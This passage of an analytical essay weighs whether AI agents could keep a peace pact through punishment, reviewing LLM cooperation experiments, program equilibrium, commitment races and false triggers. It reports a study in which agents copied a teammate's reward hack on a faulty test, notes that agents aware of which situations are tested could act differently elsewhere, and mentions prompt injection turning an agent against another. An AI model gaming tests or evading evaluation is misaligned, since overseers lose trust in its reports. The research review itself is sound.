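| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions were slightly lower with punishment at every model size. In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more.

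Revenge probably does not explain this antisocial punishment, although it may in people. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, and at two of the three sizes the pattern appeared in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. Teo treats the finding as tentative because it changed with the wording of the prompt. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

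Small models may not respond enough to other players for punishment to work. Teo asked the models what they would contribute if the others gave various amounts. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added only 0.1 to 0.2 tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter model added about 0.5 to 0.7, much like people. There was also less for punishment to prevent, because the models' contributions stayed flat or rose over time, whereas people's usually fall when they cannot punish.

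A larger model produced the opposite result. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams, giving every member the same reward for the team's success. They tested it in several group games at intervals during training. In a public goods game without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% of the available tokens after 100 training steps, fell to 31% at step 150, and recovered only to 50–53% by the end of training. The agents always started generously, but from step 150 onwards, 71% of games ended with nobody contributing in the last round.

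When Zarov and colleagues added a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. The option to punish raised contributions by about 15 percentage points at step 100 and by more than 60 at step 150. This is the best evidence so far that punishment can support cooperation between language models, because the comparison holds the model and the game constant. It is less informative about the execution premise, since agents that nearly always contribute rarely give one another reason to punish.

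*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no such benefit. In one of its games, two groups of five agents share a pool of 100 tokens. Each agent can take up to 10, and the rest is tripled and divided among all ten agents. An agent that takes 10 tokens reduces its own share of the rest by 3, so it gains 7 overall. In a second version, agents can also spend 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group.

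Sanctions could have worked here. Four teammates who each spent 1 token would take 8 from an agent, more than the 7 it gained by taking the maximum. If the agent then stopped, each teammate would gain 3 in every later round. But the models kept taking too much. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for everyone) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), they were about 0.05 further from the best outcome with sanctions than without. This may be partly because nobody could punish the other group, so a group that restrained its own members left more for outsiders to take.

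In a related game in Zarov and colleagues, agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against another team or put them into a pool that benefited all eight agents. The common pool never received more than 1% of the tokens. Early in training, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. This share later fell to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. The agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent against the other team or gave them to their own team. These choices may partly reflect the returns on offer. Still, agents that cooperate well within a team may be better suited to an alliance than to collective security.

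### Whether enough agents will join

A member that joins a punishment loses out if too few others do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. In the version that Zarov and colleagues used, at least six of eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while the hare guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not write more about self-interest. After a failed hunt, one agent considered trying for the stag again but decided that too few others would.

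The same doubt could stop members from punishing an attacker even if all of them wanted to. Members could draw lots to decide who acts, but this works only if those chosen go through with it. Zarov and colleagues tested this with a fictional crew of eight that had enough air for six, so two had to leave and almost certainly die. The crew could draw lots, but the result was not binding. Agents whose names came up left 61% of the time early in training, 77% at step 170 and 68% at step 200. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, 2 of 30 crews ran out of air because most of their chosen agents declined and nobody else volunteered.

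### Repetition, reputation and binding agreements

Agents can also punish a defector by refusing to cooperate with it, as in grim trigger. This is the only punishment available in most of the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, who compared it with other methods of supporting cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, and had the models play against each other in every combination.

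Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three games. In the public goods game, three players each chose whether to contribute. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, but the player who named it got $2 extra and the other lost $2, so each had a reason to undercut the other.

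The table shows average welfare across the four games, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Welfare | Welfare after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Basic reputation | A new partner each round, with its recent record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Fuller reputation | The records of that partner's earlier partners too | 0.23 | not tested |
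| Mediators | Players can let a mediator with a published plan move for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediators and contracts, which bind the players in advance, did better than repetition. In theory, every mechanism except basic reputation can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the differences come from how the models played. Averages can also hide unequal results. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45.

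The last column shows what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored highest. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that scored above average. Without any mechanism, this drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated in a single game. With repetition, mediators or contracts, welfare rose almost to the maximum. This supports the incentive premise, because the researchers told every model to maximise its own points and cooperation still earned the most points.

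Selection might not help an actual pact, though. The population in the simulation improved because the less successful models became rarer, including three of the six in one public goods example, not because the models learned to cooperate. Members of a pact cannot count on a rival's owner to replace an aggressive agent with a more cooperative one.

### Why changing partners hurts

When two agents meet repeatedly, the one that punishes benefits if the other reforms. If partners change every round, the benefit mostly goes to strangers, and an agent that defects can move on to a new partner. A record of defections also may not show which ones were punishments. Suppose A defects against B, and C then defects against A to punish it. If D sees only that C defected, D may punish C, even though the group needed C to punish A.

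The fuller reputation system should solve this, because D can also see what A did to B. But the models cooperated even less under it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may struggle with long histories. Cooperation increased when the researchers shortened the record and, contrary to theory, when they lowered the chance of another round.

Except for the two Gemini versions, the models also free-rode or undercut their partners in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Their next partners could see this and rarely forgave a recent defection, so a few defectors could undermine cooperation for everyone. The models were also less cooperative towards a partner that had just cooperated than towards one with no record.

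This is a problem for a pact because when A attacks B, C is in a similar position to a player who reads A's record, and reputation was the least effective of the mechanisms. Five agents that deal with one another for years would have an advantage that Tewolde and colleagues did not give their players, since C would meet A again and could benefit if A reformed.

### Cheating that spreads after someone catches it

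Punishing one agent is also meant to deter others that see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how 20,111 agents responded to a teammate's cheating in 17 experiments, most of them with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade them to write code that tricked the test and told them to report the problem instead.

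Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This cut copying from 96% to 68%.

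Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave this as their reason. They may also have learned the method from the record, which showed them code that worked when every honest solution failed. The second explanation matters for a pact because members need evidence of an attack before they can agree to punish it, and detailed evidence could teach others how to attack. Members might be safer sharing proof of who attacked while keeping the method secret.

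Early warnings worked better than penalties. When the record did not show the outcome of a cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it if no one warned them. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. If attacks spread in a similar way, pact members would have to condemn the first one before it appeared to succeed.

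Two important differences are that the cheats did not hurt other agents and that the only penalty was a written sentence about somebody else. The response also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

### Why the results conflict

Zarov and colleagues found a large benefit from punishment, but neither Teo nor Kumar and colleagues found any. Model size may explain part of this disagreement, because the larger models in Teo's study responded more to what others did. Kumar and colleagues found that larger models cooperated more, but only by about 0.06 on their 0-to-1 scale for a tenfold increase in size, so size is unlikely to be the main reason.

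Training seems to matter more. The Avalon model stayed the same size while its contributions without punishment fell from 81% to 31%. Training may also explain the disagreement about reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways besides how long they reason. Kumar and colleagues included versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning and found no clear difference in cooperation, although their estimate doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Reasoning alone therefore probably doesn't make a model free-ride.

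Instructions also affect how much models cooperate. Llama contributed almost everything in a game where nobody had given it a goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points and saw almost universal defection in single games. The argument for a pact assumes that members will attack if it benefits them, so the selfish instruction tests it better. Generous behaviour from a model without a goal is weak evidence of how it will act once its owner tells it to win.

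The number of tokens an agent must spend to punish cannot explain all the differences in results. Teo's study and the one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues both let agents spend 1 token to remove 3, and their results still differed. The ratio could matter in the shared-pool game, where 1 token removed only 2. Dasgupta and Musolesi's trained agents learned to punish only when they gained from it on balance, but none of these studies varied the ratio for a single language model to see when it would stop punishing.

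Most of the experiments also used copies of one model, which may predict one another more easily than agents from different companies would. Only Tewolde and colleagues tested mixed groups, which are closer to the five agents in the pact. In those groups, repetition alone fell well short of producing full cooperation.

### How much small games can show about dangerous agents

In all of these games, an agent that suffers a loss can still play in the next round, and nobody can destroy a victim or disable those who would punish. The patient contract-breaker in Diplomacy kept almost all of its contracts and still came out ahead, so even a contribution rate of 94–97% would be little reassurance in a peace pact.

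Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. An agent that would not spend a token to punish a free rider might fight an attacker that was likely to come for it next, or it might stay out because fighting could lead to its own destruction. Tokens have no value to a model outside the game, so these experiments cannot show which is more likely. The models may also recognise the games. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is partly because it appears so often in their training data.

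The results apply more directly to minor breaches, such as taking too much of a shared computing budget, where the losses are also small and the agents will meet again. A closer test of a peace pact would use agents from different developers, let a successful attacker permanently remove others from the game, and expose any agent that punished the attacker to the same risk.

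## Making punishment automatic

The snapback restored the sanctions on Iran automatically, but governments still had to enforce them, and two refused. A pact among AI agents could go further by having a device carry out the punishment, so that no member could hesitate, free-ride or accept a bribe after an attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can sometimes get its way by removing its own option to back down, because its opponent then has to plan around that. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, A may doubt that D wants to fight over B, but D's wishes no longer matter if D has handed the decision to fight to a machine.

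Businesses already use mild forms of automatic punishment. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival then has little to gain by undercutting them, because it knows they will match its price.

### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic punishment, a computer that would set off enough nuclear bombs to destroy all human life if it detected an attack on its owner. He meant this "doomsday machine" as a thought experiment and argued against building one because nobody could control it once it was running.

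Such a machine deters an attack only if the attacker knows about it in time. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when an American general orders an attack, so the machine doesn't deter him. A also has to be able to check that the machine exists and works, since any agent could claim to have one.

The commitment must also be irreversible. If C can switch its device off, A can still offer C a deal after attacking B. The device has to survive the attack as well, because A would obviously try to disable it first. In the first section's example, members punished only half of the attackers they caught. A device that punished all of them would double an attacker's expected loss from 12 to 24, well above its gain of 10.

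Finally, the designers have to set the device correctly, so that it responds only to a real breach, punishes the right agent and does no more harm than the members intended. Kahn's machine fails badly on the last point, since it would kill its owner too. The more irreversible a device is, the more mistakes in its settings matter, because nobody can stop it from firing by accident.

### Programs that read each other

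Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players can use software to make commitments that others can check. Each player submits a program to play a single round, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to work published in 1984.

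Suppose A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text and defects otherwise. The two texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A switches to any other program, including one that always defects, B's program detects the difference and defects, so A gets at most 1.

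Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players meet only once. The discount factor does not matter, because punishment comes in the same round as the breach. In principle, this could restrain an agent in its last round, which grim trigger cannot do.

Tennenholtz also wrote a version for any number of players. With five agents, each program compares its text with that of the other four. If one program differs, the others hold its owner to its security level. This also deals with second-order free riders. If D deletes the lines that make its program punish, the program no longer matches, and the other four punish D for that alone.

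But the program is designed for only one offender. It checks the players in order and stops at the first mismatch, so if A and B both changed their programs, C, D and E would punish only A.

Letting programs read each other's code does not guarantee a fair peace either. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain much the same range of outcomes as the folk theorem allows in repeated games, including one member collecting tribute from the rest. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

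The bigger practical problem is that any difference in the program's text counts as a breach, so a harmless software update could start a war. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that slightly different versions of the program, written by different people, will defect against each other.

### Proofs and simulations

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do, however the other's code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies one such program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No opponent can exploit it, provided its rules of logic never prove anything false.

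Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on the other finding a proof too. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. Roughly, the theorem is that if you can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The theorem therefore implies that such a proof exists.

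A more trusting program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, even though each would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Two members that both want peace could therefore still come into conflict if one's device requires proof of peaceful intentions before cooperating and the other's requires proof of hostile intentions before defecting.

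In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that runs the other program instead of trying to prove things about it. With a small probability, ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program acts against it and copies that action. Without the ε chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations averages 20 programs.

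A program that always attacks would then get 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.1, less than the 2 it could get by cooperating. More generally, cooperating is at least as good as always attacking when

1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the grim-trigger condition with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round.

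Simulation is harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, the number of simulations can grow without end. A program could instead pick one player at random to simulate, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can punish either by moving 3 of that player's points to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gets 11 when nobody responds, 8 when one of the others punishes it and 5 when both do.

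Only joint punishment deters player 2. But if player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3. C would have the same problem if it saw D strike A. Cooper and colleagues solve it by having the programs share a sequence of random numbers, so that they can simulate a common history and see who defected first. Without shared numbers, a modified program still works in this game, but simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's program can.

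### What others can learn from a neural network

These programs work because an agent's code shows how it will act. Today's AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Networks from different companies would not match if compared as text, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

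Simulation avoids the need for a proof, but C would need a full copy of A, which A has good reason to keep secret. C could instead test A's behaviour from outside. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent that knows which situations others test can behave differently in all other situations without anyone noticing. Testing therefore deters an agent only if the agent can't tell when it is being tested.

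They also prove, more generally, that reading programs adds nothing if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. In that case, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome of a single prisoner's dilemma.

Partial knowledge can still help. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs, varying how much each could learn about which program it was facing and how cautious it was. At a caution level of 80%, a program cooperated only if it calculated at least an 80% chance that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

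| Caution level | Share of uncertainty that had to be removed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

At the 80% caution level, every equilibrium was mutual defection when programs could remove 47% of the uncertainty, but every simulated population reached full cooperation when they could remove 48%. These figures come from toy programs and one measure of how similar programs are. With another measure, 7% was enough at the 50% caution level. But a pact member that one mistake could destroy would want to be very cautious, so it would need to know almost everything about the others.

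Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, use a model somewhat closer to neural networks. Each agent consists of adjustable numbers, and how it acts depends on its own numbers and the other agent's. In the simplest version, each agent has one number, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the other's number compared with its own. When agents start out about equally likely to cooperate or defect, selfish learning moves them towards cooperation if γ is greater than

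(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1/2. When Todorov and colleagues made agents learn from scratch how strongly to respond to each other, the agents did not reliably learn to cooperate. The model also assumes that each agent has full access to the other's numbers.

One way around unreadable networks is to have them write readable programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that play for them, after the players exchange code. This makes their strategies easier to audit. In a pact, however, the other members would also have to know that A had no other way to act, because A could submit a peaceful program and then attack from a computer that the program doesn't control.

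### Mediators, subagents and deposits

Members could let something simpler decide whether to punish, so that they don't have to understand one another. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to act on their behalf, and then acts as specified in advance. A mediator can't force agents to use it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both sign up, and defect for a player that signs up alone. If B signs up, A gets 2 by signing up too and only 1 by defecting on its own. If B defects on its own, A gets 1 either way. So A never does worse by signing up than by defecting on its own. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, mediators produced more cooperation between language models than repeated play did.

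Monderer and Tennenholtz also prove that, in a wide range of games, mediators can make cooperation stable against groups that break away together. That would be an advantage over grim trigger, which is designed for lone attackers. A mediator for the five agents could publish a separate response to every possible group of attackers, but the remaining members would still need enough strength to carry it out.

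The members would have to verify that the mediator follows its plan and controls the means of punishment. If the mediator were a short, ordinary program, they could check that it follows the plan even if the agents were opaque. Verifying that it controls the means of punishment is harder, because members might hold some force back. If they permanently gave the mediator enough force to defeat any of them, it would in effect be a central enforcer, and anyone who took control of it could use that force against them.

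The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that AIs could also make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can inspect. For example, D could give a subagent control over A's access to a shared data centre, with instructions to cut A off if it attacks anyone. The others would have to check that the subagent obeys its instructions and that D cannot overrule or replace it. They could check this fairly well if the subagent were a simple program. If it were a neural network with instructions in plain English, they could read the instructions but not be sure it would follow them.

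Members can also hand over something valuable in advance, which they lose if they break the rules. Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep in agreement), works this way. Operators lock up deposits to run the computers that confirm its transactions. If an operator signs contradictory statements about the record, Ethereum destroys part of the deposit and removes the operator from the system, which is called slashing. The penalty grows, up to the whole deposit, when many operators commit such offences at around the same time, because a coordinated attack is more dangerous than an isolated mistake.

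Slashing solves much of the execution problem, because members lose nothing by punishing an offender. If an attack gains 10 and the members catch 80% of attackers, a deposit of more than 12.5 would deter it. A penalty that grows with the number of offenders would also help deter joint attacks, but it would punish honest members harshly if they all ran the same faulty software.

A system can confiscate an agent's deposit without anyone understanding the agent's neural network, but it has to recognise a breach. On Ethereum, the contradictory signatures prove the breach. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that programs on Ethereum can also read one another's code, as Tennenholtz's programs do. The blockchain still couldn't detect who cut B's electricity. It would have to rely on somebody's report, and A could bribe or attack whoever made it. A deposit would also do little to deter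 an agent that expects its attack to give it control of everything.

### When both agents demand 60%

The main objection to automatic punishment is that an agent able to bind itself to punish attacks could also bind itself to punish anyone who refuses its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource.

Suppose A and B both want a stock of computer chips worth 100. If both stay flexible, they split it equally. If only one locks in its demand, the other gives way and takes 40. If both lock in, each refuses the other's demand, both devices carry out their punishments, and each agent ends up with −20. The table gives A's payoff first.

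| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | −20, −20 |

A does better by committing if B is still flexible, but by giving way if B has already committed. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, a situation AI-safety researchers call a commitment race.

Now suppose it takes each agent ten minutes to verify what the other has done. A locks in its demand at noon. At five past, B sees no commitment from A and locks in its own. By the time they learn of each other's commitments, neither can back down. Both are punished, although they could have had 50 each.

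This can happen without either agent being reckless. With these payoffs, locking in is the better choice for A whenever it thinks there is less than a one-in-seven chance that B will do the same. If each agent locks in with a one-in-seven probability, they clash about 2% of the time. A harsher punishment would make them more careful but also make each clash worse.

The race also rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through. The agents might not be greedy. A may think it fair to divide the chips by need, while B thinks it fair to divide them by contribution, and each may have promised to punish unfair demands.

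Members of a pact could have similar disagreements. If A and B both claim a data centre, A's device may count B's entry as an attack, while B's device counts A's resistance as one. A narrow ban on obvious attacks would make such disputes less likely than a rule about who deserves what, but members would still need to agree on their borders before switching on the devices.

One possible solution is a conditional commitment, in which A demands 60 unless B has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that B could exploit this by making a high demand, knowing that A will withdraw its own. A might therefore prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

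B could also refuse to look at what A has committed to, since a commitment only influences those who know about it. But then B would be unable to verify A's peaceful commitments, and the two could still clash.

Another policy is to give way only some of the time. If B accepts a demand of 60 with a probability just below 7/8 and fights otherwise, A gets slightly less than 50 on average and has no reason to make the demand. But this works only if A takes B's policy into account before it commits. If A has already committed, B gets about 32.5 on average, compared with 40 if it always gives way.

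### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk instead tries to make clashes less damaging. It studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Agents agree to reduce the damage from conflict but bargain as if the damage were unchanged. They don't have to agree on what a fair division is.

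*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* illustrates the problem using an example of two countries whose parliaments leave negotiations to representatives. Even brilliant representatives may fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome, so war remains possible. The parliaments can't remove that danger just by telling their representatives to do their best.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes renegotiation programs as one way to reduce the harm when agents' demands clash. An agent with such a program follows its original strategy if the other agent doesn't have one. If both have one, each still makes its original demand, but when the demands clash, each proposes a less harmful outcome, which takes effect if the proposals match. In one example, A and B want to give a successor different values, and their incompatible demands would cause B to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation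 programs, both still try to take over, but B doesn't set off the device.

A different method is a surrogate goal. A could come to care as much about losing a worthless token as about real damage. B could then threaten the token instead and have the same influence over A, but carrying out the threat would destroy nothing of real value. B would have to believe that A was just as likely to give in to this threat as to the original one.

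DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, give conditions under which each agent would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement. In their version, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. For the chips, this could mean each agent gets 40 after a clash and the remaining 20 go unused. If each agent still locked in its demand one time in seven, the average payoff would rise from about 48.6 to 49.8.

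But knowing about the improvement could change what the agents demand. If B stayed flexible, A would now get 60 by locking in, instead of 50. If B had locked in, A would get 40 whether it locked in or gave way, so locking in would never leave A worse off. If both agents therefore locked in every time, each would get only 40, less than before they adopted the improvement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and says agents will take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. How agents would check this is an open question. The results of DiGiovanni and colleagues also depend on assumptions about what agents believe and what they can verify about how others would have acted in other circumstances. Agents may prefer different improvements, and those that opt out may bargain more aggressively against those that take part.

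Timing may also be difficult, because surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. Developers could rule them out by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer make it. The organisation expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about them.

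In a peace pact, an attacker that expected to renegotiate its punishment would also be harder to deter. Members could allow renegotiation only when two commitments clash, and keep the full punishment for attacks. An attacker would then have a strong incentive to claim that its attack was a dispute over incompatible demands.

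## False triggers and how they spread

A false trigger is a punishment that goes off when no breach occurred, or that hits the wrong member. Because the device is automatic, it carries out a mistaken punishment without a fresh decision. The accuracy premise can hold despite some false triggers, provided they are rare enough that keeping the peace is still safer than attacking, and one mistake doesn't set off a string of others.

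### Where the errors come from

The simplest source of false triggers is noise. A transformer fails, B loses power, and B's device classifies the outage as an attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) calls this a false alarm and gives a real case. In 2018 the US Democratic Party told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The supposed hackers were testers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to imitate Russian hackers.

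An attacker can also hide a breach. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. Outside security researchers eventually found the worm because it had spread to computers all over the world.

A third party can frame a pact member. According to American officials, Russian military hackers attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses so that North Korea would get the blame. Investigators can also pick the wrong culprit when nobody has tried to frame anyone. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi. It suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

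AI agents make framing easier in one respect. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in 2025 that outsiders can manipulate agents built on language models through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. Instead of imitating A, an enemy could use this method to make A itself attack B. The evidence would correctly point to A, although neither A nor its owner had planned an attack.

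Finally, members may agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to a breach. C might scan B's network for weaknesses because it depends on B's services, and B might see the scan as preparation for an attack. The incompatible claims to a data centre discussed earlier are another example. Better sensors do not help in these cases because the members already agree on what happened.

Unlike random noise, a framer can choose when to set off a false trigger. If D can forge evidence against A, its rival, an automatic pact lets D turn every other member's force on A. Baliga and colleagues find that the most likely targets for imitation are parties with a reputation for aggression and parties whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise. So if members treat some technical signature as proof of A's guilt, that signature becomes the most useful thing for D to fake.

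### Missed attacks and false alarms

Any detector catches more attacks when it is made more sensitive, but it also accuses more innocent members. Deterrence depends on the difference between these two rates, which enters the first section's inequality as (p − q)L. Baliga and colleagues derive the same condition in a model with several possible attackers and one victim.

Suppose again that an attack gains 10 and punishment costs 30. The rates below are invented.

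| Detector setting | Attackers punished | Peaceful members punished | Extra loss from attacking | Average loss to a peaceful member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 1% | 14.7 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 21 | 3 |
| Sensitive | 95% | 65% | 9 | 19.5 |

The sensitive setting catches nearly every attacker but fails to deter an attack worth 10, because its deterrent is worth only 9. The medium setting deters most strongly, but the cautious one also deters an attack worth 10 and does a tenth as much harm to innocent members. The cautious setting is therefore the better choice unless the prize grows.

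With several suspects, the error rates also depend on how the suspects behave. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the victim weighs the evidence and what it knows about each suspect. If A becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects A more after every attack and suspects C, D and E less. C, D and E then have less reason to fear retaliation, so they attack more often too. One aggressive member can therefore weaken deterrence for the whole group, even if it never deals with the others.

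Better evidence usually helps, but Baliga and colleagues identify cases where it makes attacks more common. In one example, the victim sees ambiguous evidence 75% of the time after an attack and 25% of the time when nothing has happened. The attacker gains a third of what it would lose from retaliation. It attacks a quarter of the time, and the victim retaliates after ambiguous evidence two-thirds of the time. If the victim then learns to recognise a piece of code that proves an attack took place, and finds it after a quarter of all attacks, it always retaliates when it finds the code. But when it sees ambiguous evidence without the code, it is more inclined to suspect a false alarm and retaliates only a third of the time. Attacks rise from a quarter of opportunities to a third.

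In another example, a victim gets better at noticing attacks by one rival but mistakes many of them for attacks by a second. It becomes too unsure to retaliate against either, and both rivals then attack at every opportunity. Baliga and colleagues conclude that an attack the victim notices but cannot attribute can be worse than one it misses, because it makes the evidence about everyone else less clear. Reducing false alarms, however, always strengthens deterrence in their model.

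Successful deterrence also raises the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a pact deters so well that a real attack comes only once in 10,000 rounds, that members catch 90% of real attacks, and that a false alarm occurs in 1% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, members would face about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones, so more than 99% of alarms would be false. Members that knew this would hesitate to punish, and those that punished automatically would mostly punish innocent agents.

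Committing in advance helps with this, provided the commitment is selective. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a victim that decides afresh each time retaliates half the time after ambiguous evidence and half the time after strong evidence. If it can commit beforehand, its best plan is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) similarly advises the US government to retaliate hard when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't. The model has one victim and no pact, but the same rule would suit an automatic device, since its designers can program it to ignore weak evidence.

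### When nobody can name the culprit

If a pact withholds punishment when evidence is weak, attackers have a reason to leave weak evidence. If ten agents are equally suspect and the pact punishes one at random with a loss of 30, the culprit expects to lose only 3, less than the 10 it gained. Punishing all ten deters attacks even with a smaller penalty, because the culprit is certain to be punished. If each member has lodged a deposit and forfeits 12 after an unexplained attack, the culprit loses more than it gained. Members that know who attacked also have a reason to say so.

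With one false alarm every 100 rounds, this rule would cost each member an average of 0.12 a round, which is tolerable if peace is worth 2. Deliberate abuse is a larger problem. An outsider could inflict a loss of 120 on the group by staging one unexplained incident, and a member that cared about its relative position might pay 12 to make nine rivals pay 12 each. The rule also punishes nine innocent parties by design, which people would find hard to accept if the deposits ultimately belonged to them.

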